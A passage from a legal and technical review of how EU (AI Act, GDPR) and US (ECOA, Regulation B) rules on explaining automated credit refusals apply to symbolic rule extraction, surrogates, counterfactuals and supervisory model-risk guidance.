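Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, confirms that this date still holds for provisions that the amendment did not postpone. But an applicant who relied on Article 86 today would face two difficulties in practice.

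Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6 is the provision that makes those systems high-risk. Article 6 does not yet apply to them because it is in Section 1 of Chapter III. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

It is harder to say whether Article 86 covers systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date in December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Operators include deployers, and every system in use today was on the market before that date. Read literally, this means that no lender yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. A lender that keeps an old system without significant design changes could argue for years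 that it owes none, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte describes the exemption more narrowly, as one from "the high-risk obligations". On that reading, Article 86 might still apply, because it is not among the duties in Chapter III. The wording of the regulation supports the broader reading, but a court will probably have to decide.

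For now, a refused applicant is much safer relying on the GDPR, though it may change too. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that included a new structure for Article 22 (listed as COM(2025) 837 in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a draft from the member states appeared to drop this change.

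The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. White's summary does not mention Article 22, so the March draft is only weak evidence of what will happen to that article. The Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider, since the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 for its *Ranking* of members. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org, in *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the changes as planned. Articles 15 and 22 therefore continue to apply as the Court has interpreted them.

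### Are rules the reasons that the law requires?

Stan and colleagues describe symbolic methods as "uniquely well-suited" to these legal demands, because they produce knowledge that people can understand. For extracted rules, the argument seems to need three premises:

1. The law asks for the reasons for a decision.
2. Rules are reasons that people can understand.
3. The extracted rules are the ones that the model applied.

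The first premise is correct for the GDPR as the Court interprets it, but only partly correct for the AI Act. A log can satisfy Article 12 without containing any reasons. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision's main elements, which probably include reasons, and of the system's role. If a model recommends refusal and a loan officer confirms it, the applicant needs to know how much the recommendation counted and whether the officer could have overruled it. Rules extracted from the model do not contain this information.

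The second premise depends on the length of the rules. An algorithm is symbolic, and the Court said that an algorithm alone does not satisfy the duty. The 9,150 rules that DeepRED produced for a simple function would be little better. A rule such as "approve if at least two of the three conditions hold" is short enough, but Lage and colleagues' experiments suggest that many applicants will still struggle to work out what they could have changed. A lender that follows the Court's suggestion works this out for them.

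The third premise causes the most trouble, and whether it holds depends on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Gives the reasons the GDPR requires? | Can people understand it? | Did the model apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Only if it is right about this person | Yes, if it is small | No, it only imitates the model |
| Sufficient reason | In part, because it can omit data that the model used | Yes, if it is short | No, but it always holds for the model |
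| Built-in rule that makes the decision | Yes | Yes, if it is short | Yes, once it has its inputs |

The loan unit and the surrogate "approve only if good income and no recent default" both refuse an applicant who has been in the job for two years but has a low income and a recent default. Under the surrogate, the applicant would need both a higher income and no recent default, but either would have been enough for the loan unit to approve. If the lender gave the surrogate as its explanation, it would be describing a procedure that it did not apply.

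The Court rules out full formulas and step-by-step descriptions, so every acceptable explanation has to simplify. But an explanation can leave things out without saying anything false about the person's case. "You would have got the loan with a clean record" is a correct simplification, while "You needed both" is wrong. High average fidelity is a weak defence for a lender, because the right belongs to each person. CK's complaint was about her own score, and it would have been no weaker if the agency's account had been correct for most other customers.

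The lender can still use a surrogate to draft the explanation, if it checks each statement by querying the model and sends only the statements it has confirmed. The explanation's legal value then comes from the queries, and the surrogate only helps the lender choose which queries to run.

**A sufficient reason.** A solver can prove that the unit refuses everyone who has a low income and a recent default, whatever their time in the job. This reason applies to an applicant who meets none of the conditions, and it guarantees refusal. As a legal explanation, however, it omits time in the job, which the model also used, and the Court requires the person to be able to understand which data the company used. It also does not tell the applicant how to get the loan. A higher income alone would raise the sum 2A + 2B + C only from 0 to 2, and approval requires 3, but the applicant may think it would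 be enough because the stated reason would no longer hold. The lender could solve both problems by adding a list of the data used and a change that would have led to approval.

The Court has not ruled on whether a proved rule describes the procedure "actually applied" if the model only added up weights and never evaluated the rule. The purpose the Court gave for the right suggests that it is enough for the rule to match the model's decisions exactly. The lender could then say that the three conditions count equally, although the unit's weights are unequal. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" failed for other reasons. It did not tell CK how the agency had arrived at her score, and the score contradicted the refusal.

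**A built-in rule.** If the lender replaces the unit with the rule "at least two of three", all three premises hold for the GDPR. The rule is then the procedure the lender applies, and the lender can tell each refused applicant which conditions they did not meet and how many more they needed to meet.

This is harder if a neural network first reads the conditions from scanned documents. The network's reading is also part of the procedure, and the lender cannot use its complexity as a reason not to explain it. Access rights help, because the Court treated the credit profile that an agency generates as something the person can demand to see, and the same should apply to a recorded value such as "income below the threshold". The applicant could then have a wrong value corrected, but would still not notice concept leakage.

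Knowledge injection provides the least, because a rule that the network was trained to follow seldom gives the reason for a refusal.

### The review's checklist

Stan and colleagues turn their argument into a checklist for companies. It connects symbolic methods with duties in the GDPR and the AI Act, and with United States credit law and agency guidance. It also lists what to record, with rule paths, reports of constraint violations and links to versions as examples of minimal records. They recommend extraction when a company needs reasons without retraining its model, and hybrids when it needs a trace from the model itself. They warn of problems such as surrogates that drift away from the model and injected rules that conflict.

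A rule path is the list of conditions that led to an output. A log of rule paths records what the rules did in each case if the system is a hybrid, but what a different model would have done if the rules come from a surrogate. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a year and its surrogate has a fidelity of 98%. About 200 log entries would justify the opposite of the actual decision, misleading any investigator who relied on them. The lender should therefore also record the network's inputs and output, and flag every case in which the surrogate disagrees with the network.

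Reports of constraint violations show how often a network breaks a rule it was trained to follow, for instance by refusing an applicant who meets all three conditions. They would help the lender monitor the system and help staff notice a fault. However, most refusals break no rule, and the reports do not explain those.

Version links are probably the most valuable of the three, because a lender cannot describe the procedure it "actually applied" if it no longer knows which model it used. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the Court's judgment in CK's case, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. A lender that retrains its model every few months and deletes the old versions could lose the evidence long before a dispute ends. Retraining Ozechi's fraud detector considerably weakened the old explanations, so a newer explanation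 is a poor substitute for the original.

None of these records ensures effective human oversight under Article 14. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes, so a provider that gives loan officers a list of rules should also test whether the officers notice bad decisions.

### No required technique

Nothing in the GDPR or the AI Act requires a symbolic explanation. The Court accepted that "logic" can cover a wide range of things. It also relied on official guidelines that recommend "simple ways" of telling people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, without requiring the company to disclose the full algorithm. The phrase "where applicable" in Article 13 of the AI Act also leaves the provider free to choose whether and how the system itself produces explanatory information.

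The 2026 amendment mentions symbolic AI but gives it no advantage. A high-risk system made entirely of readable rules still has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The mention is in a new annex, which lists the types of technology that independent assessment bodies can specialise in. Symbolic AI and expert systems form one category, alongside machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents.

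A company can often follow the Court's suggestion without extracting any rules. A lender, for example, can change an applicant's income in the input, run the network again and report the result. That report is true of the model even if the model is far too complicated for a short set of rules to describe. Other true statements may be available, since Bordt and colleagues found a hundred or more counterfactuals per person, and the Court did not specify which one a company should choose. But this method takes little computation and does not rely on the third premise.

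So "uniquely well-suited" is too strong, but the claim is partly right. A statement about what would have changed the decision is useful only if it refers to something the applicant recognises, such as income or time in the job, rather than a pixel in a scanned payslip. For models that work on images or text, the lender therefore needs named conditions to give any intelligible answer.

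## What United States credit law and other regulators require

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant either the main reasons or that they have a right to ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements the act. Unlike the European duties, this duty applies whether a model or a person made the decision. The lender must send the notice, called an adverse action notice, within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

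### What the notice must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires specific reasons. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The details are in an official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Under the commentary:

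- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
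- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The notice therefore lists factors but doesn't have to state a rule. An applicant may learn that income and time in the job counted against them, but not what the thresholds were or whether meeting one would have been enough. The American duty is weaker than the European one in this respect.

The notice has to name the factors that the model used, so high fidelity is not enough to meet the accuracy requirement. Rules can match every decision while naming only a feature that is correlated with the one the model used. A lender that copied its reasons from such rules would send every refused applicant a false notice.

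The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with the judgment of their staff. The reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if a borderline score sent the application to staff who then refused it. The same principle probably applies to a hybrid model. Its explicit rules can supply the reasons if they caused the refusal, but if the neural part caused it, the lender has to find out which factors that part used.

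A lender also cannot rely only on the explanation that comes with a credit score. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four, or in some cases five, key factors that lowered a score they used. According to the CFPB, disclosing these factors does not replace giving the lender's own reasons for the refusal.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, but it does not require either. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces substantially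 similar results.

The loan unit can serve as a scorecard. It gives 2 points for a good income (A), 2 for no recent default (B) and 1 for two years in the job (C), and approves applicants who score 3 or more. An applicant with only B scores 2. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the shortfalls are as follows.

| Comparison group | Income | Recent default | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
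| Applicants with exactly 3 points | 1 | none | 1 |
| Applicants with 3 or 4 points | 1.33 | none | 0.67 |
| All applicants | 1 | none | 0.5 |

Both methods identify income and time in the job, but they rank the two differently depending on what counts as "slightly above" the pass mark. The ranking also depends on who else applies. If only 20% of applicants had a good income and 90% had been in their job for two years, the shortfalls against all applicants would be 0.4 for income and 0.9 for time in the job, so time in the job would come first.

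A lender would find it hard to defend using the last row of the table to justify naming income as the only reason. The applicant was one point short, and two years in the job would have supplied that point.

Deep networks do not award separate points for each factor, so the lender cannot apply either method directly. SHAP scores are a natural substitute. When a score is a weighted sum and the features are independent, the SHAP score for feature i is

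wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ the applicant's value. For the applicant with only B, this gives −1 for income, +1 for the clean record and −0.5 for time in the job. The two negative scores are the shortfalls in the last row with the sign reversed, so for a simple scorecard SHAP is the same as the second method.

But if the lender applies SHAP to the decision instead of the points, income and time in the job both get −1/3 and the clean record gets +1/6, so income no longer ranks ahead of time in the job. A nonlinear network has no official shortfalls to compare with either result, so a lender can't easily show that its method is "substantially similar" to an accepted one.

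### Three explanations of one refusal

A surrogate, a sufficient reason and a counterfactual can give different reasons for refusing the applicant with only B.

| Explanation | Account of the refusal | Factors for the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" | The income was too low | Income |
| Sufficient reason | A low income and a short time in the job together guarantee refusal | Income and time in the job |
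| Smallest change | A higher income or two years in the job would have led to approval | Both, or only one if the lender reports a single change |

The accurate notice names income and time in the job. The notice based on the surrogate names only income, because the surrogate's rule does not use time in the job, although the model did. Income is a true reason, but the commentary doesn't allow the lender to omit another principal reason.

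The sufficient reason includes both factors because neither is enough by itself. The unit approves applicants with a clean credit record if they have a low income but two years in the job, or a new job but a good income. Only a low income and a new job together guarantee refusal whatever the credit record.

The smallest change involves a single fact, and the lender can choose between two such changes. A program that stops at the first one it finds might report only that two years in the job would have been enough. This is true and useful to the applicant, but a notice that said only this would omit income, which is worth twice as many points. Reporting both changes solves the problem and also tells the applicant that either would have been enough, which the notice does not have to include.

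But a notice based on one sufficient reason can be incomplete. For an applicant who meets none of the three conditions, it can leave out time in the job, which is also a problem under the GDPR. The lender should therefore collect the factors from all the sufficient reasons, which here gives all three. With a larger model, the combined list could easily exceed four. In Ignatiev and colleagues' tests on German credit data, repaired rules averaged nine conditions each. The lender would then need to rank the factors, and the choice of ranking would affect which reasons the applicant sees.

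### The withdrawn circulars and the new Regulation B

The CFPB once advised lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that lenders using after-the-fact explanations that approximate a model had to be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models. This came close to requiring lenders to test a surrogate before relying on it.

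In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) decided that lenders using artificial intelligence may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the reasons they pick do not accurately identify the real ones. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, lenders that use other companies' models must also comply with ECOA.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders therefore no longer have the official explanation of how the accuracy requirement applies to complex algorithms. The requirement still applies, because it is in the commentary, which contains no exception for models that are hard to explain.

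The CFPB amended Regulation B through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, identifies three major changes, which cover discouraging people from applying, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, and none of which concerns adverse action notices.

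The CFPB now takes the position that ECOA creates no liability for disparate impact, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains as a practice that is neutral on its face but harms people in a protected group. A model that never sees race but approves one racial group less often because it uses postcodes could be an example. Lenders may therefore have less reason to audit their models for such gaps, which can be hidden by rules that make a model look fairer than it is, though other laws may still apply. Refused applicants keep the right to accurate reasons, but one person's notice cannot show a difference in approval rates.

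### What supervisors ask about the whole model

Other regulators and public bodies are more interested in whether a model works than in the reasons for one refusal. Four documents show the range:

- The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued together in April 2026.
- The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in October.
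- The transparency principles for medical devices with machine learning, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts.
- The AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency.

None of the four is binding.

| Document | Reasons for individual decisions | Documentation and testing | Approximate explanations |
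|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance | Not covered | Both | Possible as "interpretability measures", with no minimum fidelity |
| FSB draft | Appropriate information for customers | Both | Accepted, but not on their own |
| FDA principles | The logic of an output, when available | Information about development and performance | No specific standard |
| NIST framework | Explanation of the model, interpretation of its output | Both | Accepted, with advice to test them |

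### Bank models

The bank guidance replaces guidance from 2011. It describes good practice as testing a model during development, validating it (normally before first use) and monitoring it afterwards. Validation includes checking the model's design and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. That comparison measures accuracy, so a bank could do it thoroughly without learning how faithful its explanations are to the model.

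Validators can use explanations when they check a model's design. Where evaluating the model's theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. Extracted rules could reasonably serve as such a measure. A validator who read "approve exactly two of three" would quickly ask why the lender's deeper network rejects its best applicants, and could confirm the problem by querying the network once. The rules would be useful for this even if their fidelity were imperfect.

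The agencies exclude from the guidance both generative and agentic AI and fixed rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender that replaces its network with the rule "at least two of three" probably cannot use the second exclusion to avoid model validation if it derived the rule from data or from a network, because the rule's design then rests on statistics.

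The guidance has little force, because the agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator, withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. More specific expectations may therefore follow.

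### International financial supervisors

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements, reviews six national guidelines on model risk. Only a couple mention explainability, but most imply it, since a bank can hardly document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions without understanding the model. A deep network would have difficulty meeting the guidelines if they were applied strictly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use complex models that perform better, with safeguards. For models that set a bank's required capital, these could include limits on where the bank uses them or a minimum for the result.

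They count decision trees as interpretable in themselves, and discuss SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as ways to explain other models. Anchors appear only in a footnote, as an improved version of LIME. They warn that such explanations can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They also repeat the claim that people can understand only about seven rules, though the experiments on readers don't justify such a definite limit.

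According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2025 paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could make the use of a complex model conditional on explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risk is high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

In its draft, the FSB treats explainability as a matter of degree. It advises firms not to rely too heavily on a single after-the-fact method and, where appropriate, to combine two or more, which it calls triangulation. This helps only if the methods make different mistakes. For the applicant with only B, the surrogates "approve if A and B" and "approve if A" both give low income as the reason for refusal, and both leave out time in the job. Running the model on the same applicant with two years in the job would reveal the omission.

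The FSB also describes other controls for models that remain hard to explain. In its retail lending example, a firm wants to use a model with hundreds of features and complicated interactions. Its consumer experts remove features that correlate with protected characteristics, and the firm sets higher performance standards, monitors the model closely and compares it with the older model. It also uses after-the-fact explanations, but only as one source of evidence. If these controls are not enough, the FSB suggests that the firm consider a more explainable model even if it performs worse, a position close to Rudin's.

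These controls could make the model safer without producing accurate notices. An American lender that followed the example would still have to work out why it refused each applicant.

Some supervisors also want to examine models for themselves. The FSB describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities from Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia on a prototype for testing banks' models. The tool is meant to show which factors influenced a decision and how much changing them would affect it. Such direct tests would make it harder for a bank to satisfy its supervisor with a set of rules that makes its model look better than it is.

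### Medical devices and the NIST framework

Under the FDA's principles, manufacturers should tell doctors, patients and others about a device's intended use, its performance, its known limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles with a network that nobody can explain, provided it communicates the evidence on performance. That may be reasonable for software that reads scans, if doctors can check its results against later diagnoses. But it gives patients less than refused borrowers get under Regulation B, which entitles them to the specific reasons for the refusal.

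The NIST framework is voluntary and covers every industry. It lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, the opposite of their own usage. A supplier and a bank could therefore agree on an "explainable" model and expect different things.

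No regulator appears to have said whether rule extraction is adequate. The closest guidance comes from NIST, which is not a regulator. The playbook that accompanies its framework lists model extraction as one possible way to explain a system and recommends testing explanations for properties such as fidelity and consistency, but it sets no minimum for either.
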